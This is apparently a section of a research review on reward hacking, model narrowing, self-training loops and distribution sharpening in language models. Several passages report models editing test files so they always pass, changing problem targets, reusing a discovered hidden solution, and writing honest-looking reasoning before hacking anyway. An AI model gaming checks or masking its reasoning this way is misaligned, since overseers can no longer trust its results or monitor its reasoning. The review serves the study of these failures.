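In the gridworlds, the exploit was among the first things a competent model tried, but hacks in programming tasks can be much harder to find. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies a number game in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both the file with the problem and the file with the test, and training rewards it for passing the test. A separate check of the arithmetic, which the model never sees, shows whether it solved the original problem.

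Of eight models trained with reinforcement learning alone, two learned to hack and the other six got better at the game. This is consistent with less exploration preventing hacks, but Khalifa and colleagues don't measure how often these six tried a hack during training. The game may also have been easy enough to win without hacking.

The researchers then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the test, and about 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, were hacks. Immediately after fine-tuning, the models still hacked almost never. During reinforcement learning, several that had previously stayed honest learned to hack, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up hacking on 96.3% of problems. When the researchers removed the hacks from the fine-tuning data and repeated the training, its hacking rate stayed near zero, and it solved about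 78% of problems honestly. (Flaws that pass from one model to another through generated data can also build up over several generations.)

Llama 3.1-8B did not learn to hack from the examples, and some smaller models hacked on fewer than 20% of problems. In another experiment, which varied the share of hacks in a fine-tuning set of fixed size, models learned to hack sooner when the share was higher.

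Nearly all of the Qwen model's hacks changed the test so that it always passed. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to hack without any examples always changed the problem's target number instead. Training had therefore concentrated each model on a single way to cheat. Khalifa and colleagues also cite the drop in the larger model's hacking rate, from 96.3% with greedy decoding to 85% at a temperature of 1, as evidence of collapse. That seems a weak argument, since a fully collapsed model would hack at about the same rate at both settings.

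The two studies suggest that less exploration can either prevent a reward hack or reinforce it. If a hack is rarer than the honest solution, a narrow model may learn the honest solution and never find the hack. If the model finds the hack first, or has already learned it from examples, narrowing makes it repeat the hack and stop trying anything else. In Countdown-Code, some models that had been solving problems correctly stopped doing so as hacking spread.

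In other experiments, models varied in how easily they found hacks. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which used about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit, Qwen 3 models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. But Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b reliably learned to hack a varied set of programming tasks, and then hacked unfamiliar ones as well. So a developer can't assume that the next model will also miss a flaw that one model missed.

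Reinforcement learning can make a model narrower and still leave it more prone to reward hacking. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a closely related model trained with much more reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, gives the hacking rates as 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero. The benchmark paper calls the comparison strong evidence, while the survey calls it suggestive. "Suggestive" seems more accurate, because one pair of models can't separate the effect of exploration from the effects of everything else that changed.

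### Learning about a hack without discovering it

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and other researchers at Anthropic reported that models that learned to hack programming tasks also misbehaved on unrelated tests. According to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, these models were given knowledge of the hacks, either in the prompt or through training on synthetic documents before reinforcement learning. The experiments therefore show what can follow once a model knows about a hack, but not how likely a model is to discover one unaided.

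Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute reproduced both versions with Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS models. When the prompt described the hacks but told the model not to use them, every model learned to hack in most settings they tried. Training on documents was less effective. Before reinforcement learning, and without a description of the hacks in the prompt, the original models never hacked and the document-trained ones did very rarely.

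The researchers had to encourage exploration before the document-trained models learned to hack. They used larger groups of attempts and relaxed a limit on how quickly training could raise a token's probability. Both Olmo models then learned to hack, but both GPT-OSS models did so only when the prompt also described the hacks. This is fairly direct evidence that limited exploration can prevent hacking, even in a model that has read about the hack. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety, though, because the researchers changed more than one setting.

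Preserving diversity doesn't always speed up hacking. In tests by Golechha and colleagues on a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, a weaker KL penalty led to faster hacking. A stronger penalty keeps a model closer to its more varied starting point, but it also slows the growth of a newly discovered hack. In two comparisons, though, models trained with the penalty more often wrote reasoning that appeared to solve the problem honestly and then hacked anyway, so a developer who checks the reasoning for hacks could miss those cases. The researchers caution that they haven't repeated these comparisons enough to establish the cause.

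### Finding the flaw before release

Developers benefit from exploration only if they look for hacks in the right places. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play ten games of *Wordle*. The models had a memory of earlier games, and the solution was hidden somewhere they could find it. They often needed several games to discover it, and once they had used it, they almost always used it again. A test that stopped after the first game would have missed much of the cheating. The models weren't trained between games, so a hack can become habitual within a single long task even without training.

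A developer can search for rare hacks directly instead of waiting for them to appear. Lyu and colleagues identified the patterns that could take over by auditing the judge on known patterns and sampling the model 4,000 times. This approach works only for hacks the developer has thought of. EleutherAI has tested a method that steers a model towards exploits, then corrects for the steering to estimate how often they would occur naturally. Early in training, when a warning would be most useful, the estimates were too low by orders of magnitude.

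Anthropic acknowledged in an assessment of cybersecurity incidents that its pre-release audits had not warned it of severe misalignment. Low diversity is only one possible reason. The company has since added tests that include a security exercise with no legitimate solution. Because a model cannot solve it honestly, any tendency to cheat is easier to see.

Developers also train models to search for failures in other models, a practice called automated red-teaming, and these models' attempts can become less varied too. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), the variety of one model's attempts fell to 50% of its starting level after 12 training iterations against a fixed target, and to 89% when the target was also being trained, though each figure comes from a single run. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski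 and colleagues, 2026) recommends measuring success separately for each kind of failure, since a model could otherwise score well by producing only one. For example, a model that tries only one of ten kinds of failure could succeed 90% of the time and still leave the other nine untested.

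## Does training on a model's own outputs make it narrower each round?

The red-teaming model in Tava's experiment lost half its variety within one training run. Developers also train new models on text that earlier models wrote, so a loss in one model can carry over to the next. Researchers call it self-training when a model learns from its own outputs or from those of an earlier model in its line. Narrowing could compound through three different loops:

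- In self-improvement, a model answers a set of questions, a checker or judge picks the better answers, and the developer trains the model on them. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) describes a current version in which the model also writes the problems and verifies its own data.
- In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher's answers. Olmo 3's reasoning version, whose fine-tuning examples came from two teachers, went through one such step. The process becomes a loop when the student goes on to teach another model.
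- On the web, people publish AI-written text, and developers collect it along with everything else when they train future models.

The loops differ in how strictly the data is selected and how much human text stays in it. Distillation can also spread a rare behaviour instead of losing it, as happened with the few reward hacks in Khalifa and colleagues' fine-tuning data.

### Losing rare answers by chance

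Suppose a model gives a certain answer with probability 0.001, and a developer trains its successor on 1,000 samples from that model. The chance that the answer appears in none of them is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. If the answer is missing and the successor exactly copies the frequencies in its training data, neither it nor any later model trained the same way will give that answer.

Over five rounds, the chance of losing the answer rises to about 73%. When the answer survives, it has usually become more common, so its average share across many such experiments is still 0.001, even though it disappears from most of them.

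Real networks generalise, so they can give some probability to answers that were missing from their data. Larger samples also help. With 10,000 samples, the same answer has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of disappearing in a given round, but an answer ten times rarer still has a 37% chance.

### Sharpening that builds on itself

Selection can narrow a model even with unlimited samples. Suppose a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, and each round of training squares the two probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. The more common answer's share rises to 69%, 84%, 96% and 99.8% over four rounds.

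*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) studies a simple form of self-judgement in which the reward for each answer is the logarithm of the probability the model gives it. With a KL penalty of weight 1, the optimal model gives each answer a probability proportional to the square of its original probability. If the developer repeats this with the updated model, the exponent on the original probabilities doubles each round, to 2, 4, 8 and 16.

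The growth is slower when the reward stays fixed and the developer only resets the reference model to the latest version. Each round then multiplies an answer's probability by the same factor, which gives

$$\pi_t(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{t\,r(y)/\beta}$$

after t rounds. If the original model remains the judge throughout, the exponents are 2, 3, 4 and 5. The table shows the leading answer's share in both cases.

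| Round | Original model stays the judge | Updated model becomes the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 69% | 69% |
| 2 | 77% | 84% |
| 3 | 84% | 96% |
| 4 | 88% | 99.8% |

Both columns assume β = 1. At β = 0.1, the first round alone would raise the exponent to 11 and the leading answer's share to 99%, so later rounds could raise that share only slightly.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) state in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, with a fixed reward, i rounds with resets have the same optimum as one run with the penalty's weight, β, divided by i. Ten rounds at β = 0.1 are therefore equivalent to one at 0.01, which is enough to turn a 52–48 split among raters into near-unanimity. A developer who reports only β leaves out how far the resets let the model move.

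*Scaling Up RL* (2025) resets periodically because the penalty otherwise dominates long training runs and slows learning. In Ackermann and colleagues' tests, resets also raised a small model's win rate on a summarising task from 62% to 78%, and no single weaker penalty matched that result. Training methods with the same optimum can therefore produce different models, and the formula may not predict how much variety a real run loses.

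### Model collapse and the reply to it

Shumailov and colleagues drew wide attention to these loops with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) restates their result that a bell curve repeatedly refitted to samples from its previous fit eventually shrinks to a single point. Small language models also got worse at predicting real text when researchers retrained them on their own outputs. Researchers call this model collapse, though some use the term for lost variety and others for rising error.

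Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, pointed out that in most of these experiments, new data replaced the old data each round. On the web, new text is added to the old. They trained a series of language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on short stories, and had each model write a new dataset as large as the original. Error on unseen stories from the original set rose every round when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones.

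Their analysis of a series of linear models explains the difference. When each round's data replace the last, every round adds the same amount of error, so ten rounds produce ten times as much as one. When the data accumulate, the error added in round i is proportional to 1/i², so the total never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first round's error. Keeping the original data matters more than the size of the dataset. When models were trained on a larger dataset of purely synthetic text each round, error still grew, though more slowly.

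This is strong evidence against the prediction that AI text on the web will make future models useless, but weaker evidence that models will keep producing rare answers. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained image models on photographs of faces. When data accumulated, these models still produced both men and women but apparently stopped producing glasses and accessories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in the language experiment, so those stories had probably already lost some of the variety of human writing.

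Wright and colleagues found that factual variety rose across releases of most model families. The web contained more and more AI text over that time, so the rise also counts against a rapid collapse. It doesn't show that the AI text was harmless, because developers changed much else between those releases.

### Self-training without selection

If nobody selects the answers, self-training has no built-in tendency to sharpen a model. The average update from exact samples of a model's own distribution is

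$$\sum_y\pi(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)=\nabla\sum_y\pi(y)=0,$$

because the probabilities always add up to one. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, use this argument to explain an experiment in which a model sharpened anyway. Qwen3-1.7B answered 3,000 factual questions, trained on all its answers, and repeated the process for five rounds. Its accuracy on a separate multiple-choice test hardly changed, at 57.3% before and 56.7% after. But the average entropy at each token fell by 60% between the first set of answers and the fifth.

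Two common settings caused the drop. The training software went through each answer twice, which pulled the model towards that answer. The software that generated the answers also used top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach a set probability, here 95%. If one token has a probability of 96%, the sampler always picks it, and the alternatives never reach the training data. This applied to 73% of tokens at first and 90% after five rounds, so sampling excluded alternatives more often as the model's probabilities became more concentrated. When Sumit and colleagues removed both settings, entropy stayed flat, though they ran that version only once.

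The model's confidence also became less reliable. Among the fifth of test questions on which it was most confident, accuracy fell from 87% to 80%. But most of the overall rise in confidence was reversible. Choosing a temperature each round to restore the starting model's average entropy on the test questions corrected calibration almost as well as choosing one using the correct answers. Keeping entropy constant doesn't guarantee that rare answers survive, since chance can remove them even when the average update is zero.

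### Accuracy rises while variety falls

Self-improvement selects answers, usually for correctness. In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on their own answers to mathematics, programming and common-sense questions. They checked the answers against known solutions, then tried supervised fine-tuning on the right answers, DPO on pairs of right and wrong answers, and alternating between the two.

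First-attempt accuracy generally rose for four or five rounds and then levelled off. On grade-school mathematics, the alternating method raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 62% to 73%. Meanwhile, the 50 answers Mistral-7B gave to each problem became more alike in wording and meaning, and on mathematics they used fewer different equations. Variety fell among the correct answers as well as the wrong ones, so the removal of errors can't explain the whole change.

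The starting model could already solve nearly all the newly solved problems within 64 attempts. Wu and colleagues conclude that self-improvement mostly teaches a model to pick good answers from those it could already give. They ran that test only on the starting model, so it doesn't show whether later versions lost the ability to solve other problems. Two of the three methods reduced accuracy on algebra problems from a different benchmark. The third, DPO, raised it, but the accuracy gap between easy and hard problems widened.

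*Semantic Voting* (2025) later found similar narrowing: self-improvement on translation and summaries reduced variety in meaning more than variety in wording. The paper suggests that this may not matter in practice, since developers rarely repeat self-training over many rounds and users can raise the temperature to get more variety. The first reason looks weaker now that methods such as *On-Policy Self-Training* are built around repeated rounds. Raising the temperature also brings back bad answers.

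*DIVE* (2025) modifies the training loop to preserve variety. In every round, its models' answers were more varied than those from an ordinary loop, and the gap grew. The gap would grow this way if the loss of variety compounded in the ordinary loop, although the modified loop may also have been adding variety. Replacing the data each round doesn't have to reduce accuracy. *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025) replaced its entire dataset each round with new solutions from the model, one per question, and still reported meaningful gains.

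### Do checks, human data and several models protect rare answers?

Filtering a model's outputs before retraining on them can improve average quality for many rounds. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it 40 times on its own images. In each round, they kept the 10% that a separate classifier rated most realistic. The best generator scored 21.2 on a measure where lower is better, close to the 17.6 scored by one trained on 60,000 real images. Without the classifier, the images degraded severely.

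Rare kinds of image did less well. Yi and colleagues had to select the best images separately for each digit, because the easiest digits would otherwise have dominated the dataset. Even then, they report that the classifier rejected harder-to-generate varieties disproportionately often. Their theory, which uses linear regression, predicts that repeated checking draws a model towards the verifier's estimate of the truth. If that estimate is slightly wrong, the model improves at first, then stops improving or gets worse.

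Human selection can narrow a model in the same way. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, consider users who see several outputs and keep one, as people do with the image generator Midjourney. If users choose from a very large number of outputs, t rounds of retraining on their choices are equivalent to RLHF with β = 1/t. In the long run, the model produces only the outputs with the highest reward. Choosing from fewer outputs slows this down, since with four options no output can become more than four times as likely in one round.

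Selection can also undo the protection that comes from keeping earlier data. Qiao and colleagues prove this for a bell curve when each round adds only the samples closest to a fixed target. The variance falls towards zero even though all the earlier data stay in the pool. After nine additions, each as large as the original dataset, the original data make up only a tenth of the pool, and their share keeps shrinking.

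Keeping a constant share of fresh human data in each round gives firmer protection. In Ferbach and colleagues' analysis, if half of every round's data comes from people, an answer that makes up 1% of the human data can't fall below 0.5% of the model's outputs, however rarely users choose it. This guarantee assumes that the model fits its training data perfectly and that nobody filters the human half.

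Even a stable count of rare examples can be misleading. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) studies small training pools that mix fresh real examples with synthetic ones, where a rare category starts at 5%. The category's count can hold steady or grow while its most typical members disappear, because majority examples drift across the boundary. The study didn't test language models on religion, but a language model might similarly mention a minority religion as often as before while describing it in terms that fit the majority's.

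Using several models instead of one can help over many rounds. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model for training. They then pooled the copies' outputs and divided these among the copies for the next round. A single model was best at predicting real Wikipedia text in the first few rounds, but four models did best on average over ten rounds. With larger models, 16 did best.

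Real text also helped, especially when there was only one model, but replacing 10% of the synthetic text with real text barely changed the best number of models. Hodel and West measured average prediction error, which rare facts barely affect, so their results don't show that several models preserve rare answers. Their main experiments also generated text by searching for likely continuations, which probably degraded the models more than ordinary sampling would have.

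### When a model sets its own standard

Training a model doesn't change how a mathematics checker grades its answers. Many questions about values have no such checker, so a developer may ask the model itself to judge. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes a training loop that does this. The model writes several answers to each prompt, scores them, and trains with DPO to prefer the answers it scored higher. The updated model then writes and judges the next set. Developers hope it becomes a better judge each round.

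Suppose an early version of a model advises employees to defer to their managers in 60% of disputes, and it favours that advice to the same degree when scoring answers. Training strengthens this bias in both its answers and its scoring. The average score rises every round, which looks like progress, although no person has decided that deference is better. If the judge behaves as in the doubling example, the opposite advice makes up only 4% of answers after three rounds. About 74% of batches of eight answers would then not include it, so even an impartial new judge would usually be unable to choose it.

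Researchers have demonstrated parts of this process. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that models, including ones trained to reason at length, rate their own answers higher than a reference standard does. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that reward models favour the style of the model they were built from, which could inflate the rewards of related models. In a single run by Sumit and colleagues, a model became more overconfident when only the answers it was most confident about were kept. They cite a proof by Fu and colleagues that this kind of filtering prevents model collapse in one theoretical setting, so its effect may depend on the setting and on what researchers measure.

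No experiment described here tracks a model's values through several rounds of judging itself, so the claim that an early lean would become entrenched is an extrapolation from the arithmetic, the evidence of self-preference and the loss of variety in mathematics. Real judges also score answers on more than resemblance to their own, and a judge that marks down bad arguments could correct a lean. The same process could also entrench a lean that a developer might want, such as one towards honesty.

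The design of the loop affects how quickly the judge's standard changes. In *On-Policy Self-Training*, the judge is a running average of the model's weights over many training steps, so brief changes in the model have little effect on it, though lasting ones eventually reach it. A frozen judge can't drift, but it keeps pushing the model toward the judge's original preferences.

Human judges may drift as well. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) analyses a loop in which users' preferences shift along with the model's outputs, and identifies preference drift and diversity collapse as risks. Its experiments used image generators and GPT-2, an early language model, and don't show how fast real users' preferences would shift. The covertly slanted chatbot in Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla's experiment barely moved political opinion, so people's politics, at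 least, may drift slowly.

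## Is a sharper distribution simply justified confidence?

A model that judges its own answers can reinforce an early mistake, but if it initially favours the right answer, the same process makes it more reliable. A nurse who asks about a drug wants the correct dose every time. A developer who trains a model to refuse requests for help with weapons wants it to refuse on every attempt. On this view, a model that can identify better answers should have a narrower output distribution.

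### Reliability and the odds of a harmful reply

Suppose a model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 conversations. Sharpening that squares the odds (the probability of a harmful reply divided by the probability of a safe one) cuts the rate to about once in 100 million.

The gain also holds when people repeat a request. If a model answers a dangerous request 1% of the time, someone who sends it 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. Squaring the odds lowers that chance to about 1%. A high pass@100 is useful to someone looking for a hard proof, but the developer wants it to be low for dangerous requests.

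With two possible answers, sharpening helps only when the right one is already more likely. If a model gives the wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%, squaring the odds raises the wrong answer's share to 69%.

A developer can't tell from an average failure rate which case applies. The 100 harmful replies in a million could come from a tiny chance in every conversation, or from one conversation in 6,000 in which a user has found a wording that works 60% of the time. In the second case, squaring the odds raises the expected number from 100 to about 115. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) describes refusal as robust if it survives paraphrasing, translation, role-play and jailbreaks (prompts written to get round safety training). Sharpening acts on each prompt separately, so it can make refusals more reliable for the original wording of a request but less reliable for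 a rewording that already works more than half the time.

With more than two answers, a little sharpening can improve accuracy even where the likeliest answer is wrong, but further sharpening eventually pushes the right answer's probability toward zero. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 30%, one wrong answer has 35%, and 35 rare mistakes have 1% each. Squaring the probabilities and rescaling them raises the right answer to 42%, because the rare mistakes almost vanish. Using the fourth power instead gives it 35%, and the tenth power gives it 18%.

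### Judging answers and finding them

Huang and colleagues developed their theory of the sharpening mechanism to try to explain how a model could improve without outside feedback. Self-training can't add information the model lacks, but it can make existing knowledge easier to use. They start from the observation that models are often better at judging answers than at producing them. Finding two primes whose product is 8,633 takes some searching, but checking that 89 × 97 works takes one multiplication. Similarly, software can easily compute the probability a model assigns to a given answer, but finding the model's most likely answer is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning nobody knows an efficient method that always works.

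Sampling can approximate a search for the model's most likely answer: the model writes 50 answers, and the one with the highest likelihood is kept. Huang and colleagues tried this on six tasks with seven models, and it was often more accurate than greedy decoding. On competition mathematics problems, correct answers from Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, also tended to have higher likelihoods than its wrong ones.

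Writing 50 answers to every question takes a lot of compute. A developer can instead run the search on a set of training questions and fine-tune the model on the selected answers, so that it learns to produce such answers at the first attempt. Huang and colleagues did this for some of their models and tasks, and accuracy improved.

They use "sharpening" to mean any shift towards answers that the model itself rates highly. The rating can be the answer's probability, but it can also be a score the model gives as a judge. Their theory assumes that these ratings track quality, which they acknowledge is an assumption. It also requires the starting model to give good answers enough probability to appear in the samples. They show that reinforcement learning can relax this second requirement if it deliberately explores. So even in this theory, the model has to produce varied answers before sharpening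 can work.

### Training a model to be more certain

A more direct approach rewards certainty itself. Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, lowered models' entropy without using any correct answers. They tried three methods:

- Fine-tuning on the model's own outputs, with an objective that lowers the entropy at each token.
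- Reinforcement learning in which low entropy is the only reward.
- Adjusting the token probabilities while the model answers, which requires no training.

With the second method, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model matched or beat versions trained with GRPO and a similar method on 60,000 labelled examples. With the third, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model did as well as or better than GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark. The third method was also three times as efficient as self-consistency, which takes a vote over many answers. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* describes the idea behind this work as bringing out reasoning ability that models already have after supervised fine-tuning.

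These results are strong evidence that models' preferences among their own answers contain useful information. They are weaker evidence that certainty improves reasoning in general. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) found gains across several model families, but some of the largest came from mathematics models that had started at or near zero because they struggled to follow instructions. For those models, part of the gain probably came from learning to answer in the expected form. (Models that already followed instructions well improved too.)

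The reason for the gains is also uncertain. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) criticises the analysis by Agarwal and colleagues as limited. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, cite research in which models improved at mathematics even with rewards negatively correlated with correctness. If such rewards can help, an improvement under an entropy reward doesn't by itself show that the model's confidence was justified.

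### Sampling from a sharpened base model

If reinforcement learning mainly sharpens a base model, a developer should be able to get similar gains by sampling from a sharpened version of that model, with no training at all. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this idea. Their target is the power distribution,

$$\pi_\alpha(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{base}}(y')^\alpha},$$

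where α is greater than 1. Their main experiments used α = 4.

Power sampling differs from a low sampling temperature, which sharpens one token at a time. Suppose a model starts a solution with method A 40% of the time and always finishes it the same way. It starts with method B 60% of the time and then chooses among three equally likely endings, so each complete answer using B has a probability of 20%. With α = 2, low temperature squares the probabilities of the first choice, and after rescaling the model chooses B 69% of the time. If power sampling squares the probabilities of complete answers instead, the model chooses A 57% of the time.

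Karan and Du argue that this helps reasoning, because some early steps look promising on average but lead only to unlikely continuations. But it can also hurt. If the three endings of B are three valid derivations of the right answer and A is wrong, the original model is right 60% of the time and the sharpened one 43%. A majority vote over the original model's final answers would choose correctly. Strong sharpening therefore helps only when the most likely complete response is right, and that response can be wrong even when the most likely final answer is right.

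Computing the power distribution exactly would require summing over every possible response, so Karan and Du approximate it. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. Then, ten times, the software picks a random earlier point, has the model rewrite everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version based on the likelihoods of both versions. The model then writes the next block. On their mathematics problems, this generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

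The table shows Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy, scored on one final answer per question. MATH500 is a set of competition problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO, trained on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

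Power sampling came close to GRPO on mathematics and science and beat it on programming, which the GRPO training hadn't covered. But low temperature alone accounted for 19 of the 25 points that power sampling gained on MATH500. Power sampling's largest advantage over GRPO, about 60 points for Phi-3.5-mini on HumanEval, is also not very informative, because GRPO had lowered that model's score from 21% to 13%.

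With many attempts, power sampling solved more MATH500 problems than GRPO did and about as many as the base model. This is odd, because a sharpened distribution should favour fewer solutions. Talwar and colleagues offer an explanation. They found that the available samplers don't reach the power distribution with a realistic amount of compute and mostly just search for likely answers. For example, they tested the sampler from *Power-SMC* (2026), which extends many partial answers in parallel and has similar accuracy to Karan and Du's method at 7 to 40 times the speed. When they ran it with 64 partial answers, the effective number was only about eight after 64 tokens.

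They compared Power-SMC with a much simpler search that generates 16 answers in parallel and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most likely and copies them. On MATH500, the simple search raised the Qwen2.5-7B base model's accuracy to 70.0%, and Power-SMC raised it to 70.6%.

They then fine-tuned models towards the power distribution itself. Compared with low temperature, this raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 75.4% to 78.4% on MATH500 and from 35.1% to 41.0% on GPQA. Phi-3.5-mini gained only two points over low temperature on MATH500 and did worse than with Power-SMC. The Qwen base model collapsed into overly short answers, so they reported no score for it. Talwar and colleagues conclude that faithful sharpening helps only when the starting model already suits the task.

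They also varied α for the Qwen Instruct model. A value of 1.5 improved pass@k at large k, while higher values reduced it. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a little sharpening made a less likely right answer more common and further sharpening made it rarer.

On harder problems, the sampler's results depend heavily on the starting model. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied Karan and Du's sampler to the Qwen3-4B base model on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. The sampler solved 10.0% of 90 problems from 2022–2024, the same as ordinary sampling and slightly less than greedy decoding. It solved 13.8% of 30 problems from 2025, about the same as greedy decoding. Across both sets, the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%.

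### When the likeliest response is a short guess

*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) compared sharpening with training on a task reward. For the task reward, software checked each final answer against the known solution. For sharpening, the reward was the logarithm of the response's probability under the original model. Everything else about the training stayed the same, and neither version used a KL penalty.

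The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on MATH500.

| Stage | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.3% | 87.5% |
| Sharpening, best checkpoint | 63.5% | 88.9% |
| Sharpening, last checkpoint | 19.6% | 26.3% |
| Sharpening with fixed-length responses, last checkpoint | 60.0% | 79.6% |
| Task reward, last checkpoint | 66.9% | 87.9% |

Sharpening raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy from 38.2% to 40.9% at the best checkpoint, but accuracy had fallen to 1.9% by the last one. Training on the task reward instead raised it to 51.5%. In a run with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the sharpening reward kept rising while accuracy fell, so the problem was the objective itself, not a failure to optimize it. A developer who watched only the reward wouldn't know when to stop, and finding the best checkpoint requires problems with known answers.

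The collapse happens because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Each extra token can only lower that product, so short responses have an advantage. Suppose a model sometimes skips the working and writes a five-token guess. If each token has a probability of 50%, the guess has a probability of about 3%. A correct 200-token solution, with each token at 95%, has a probability of about 1 in 28,000, so the guess is about 900 times as likely. The original model still writes worked solutions most of the time because there are so many of them. But sharpening favors the responses that are individually most probable, so it favors the guess over every worked solution.

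Mittal and colleagues tested this explanation by training on responses of a fixed length, so that stopping early no longer raised the likelihood. Accuracy then held at 60.0% instead of falling to 19.6%. But pass@16 still fell eight points from its starting level, so sharpening must also lose solutions for reasons other than the preference for short answers.

The comparison is less favourable to task rewards than their summary suggests. They also tested beam search, which keeps several likely partial answers at each step and needs no training. With the same Qwen model, it scored 69.2% on MATH500, the highest of any method compared. On another set of mathematics problems, power sampling scored 30.7% and the task reward 27.2%. On harder competition problems with the Qwen3 model, the task reward was clearly better than both beam search and power sampling.

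(Their power sampling scores may be too low. With α = 1, the sampler should reproduce the original model, but it scored 47.7% on MATH500, compared with 58.3% for ordinary sampling.)

Mittal and colleagues also combined the two objectives. With strong sharpening (α = 4), the Qwen2.5 model ended at 19.4% on MATH500 when the task reward was weak and at 65.6% when it was 100 times as strong. The task reward made the most likely responses correct, which the model's own likelihoods couldn't guarantee. So a sharp distribution can reflect justified confidence, but only if the evidence that shaped it supports that confidence.

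### Error, choice, representation and risk

Every test so far used questions with a right answer. For other questions, it may make no sense to ask whether the most likely answer is right. Dhingra proposes sorting requests into four contexts, based on what variation in the answers would mean.

| Context | Aim | What variation means | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | True answers and sound reasoning | Error | The capital of France |
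| Interactional | Usefulness to the person asking | Choice | Ideas for a story |
| Societal | Fair portrayal of people and cultures | Representation | Which people appear in generated stories |
| Safety | Robust adherence to rules | Risk | Refusing instructions for making a weapon |

The safety context includes more than refusals. Businesses often need a chatbot to give every customer the same answer, and rules for medicine, law and finance may require answers that an auditor can trace and reproduce.

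One request can belong to several contexts. Dhingra gives the example of someone asking how to manage severe chronic pain. The facts about drug interactions should be the same every time, and no answer should suggest a dangerous dose. But the suggested treatments should vary widely, including medicines and therapy.

Training for one context can harm another. Dhingra cites evidence that reward models trained for safety penalise African American English, so making outputs more consistent can also make them less representative. Conversely, leaving age and race out of a medical answer may avoid stereotypes but can make a diagnosis less accurate. Dhingra's framework identifies such conflicts but doesn't explain how to resolve them. Dhingra presents the four contexts as examples rather than a complete list.

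Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, distinguish eight types of task and define what counts as a meaningful difference in each. "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" has one answer, so no variation is useful. "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has many, and different correct answers are welcome. A question about how many divisors 196 has should always get the same answer, though the method can vary. Stories should differ in plot or setting, and advice should differ in viewpoint. The remaining types are random choices, open-ended design problems and encyclopedia questions.

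Dhingra treats divergent chains of reasoning as a sign of unreliability, while Jain and colleagues want different strategies that lead to the same answer. The coverage studies support Jain and colleagues when a problem is hard and someone can check the result. Dhingra's preference for consistency makes more sense when someone will read only one answer.

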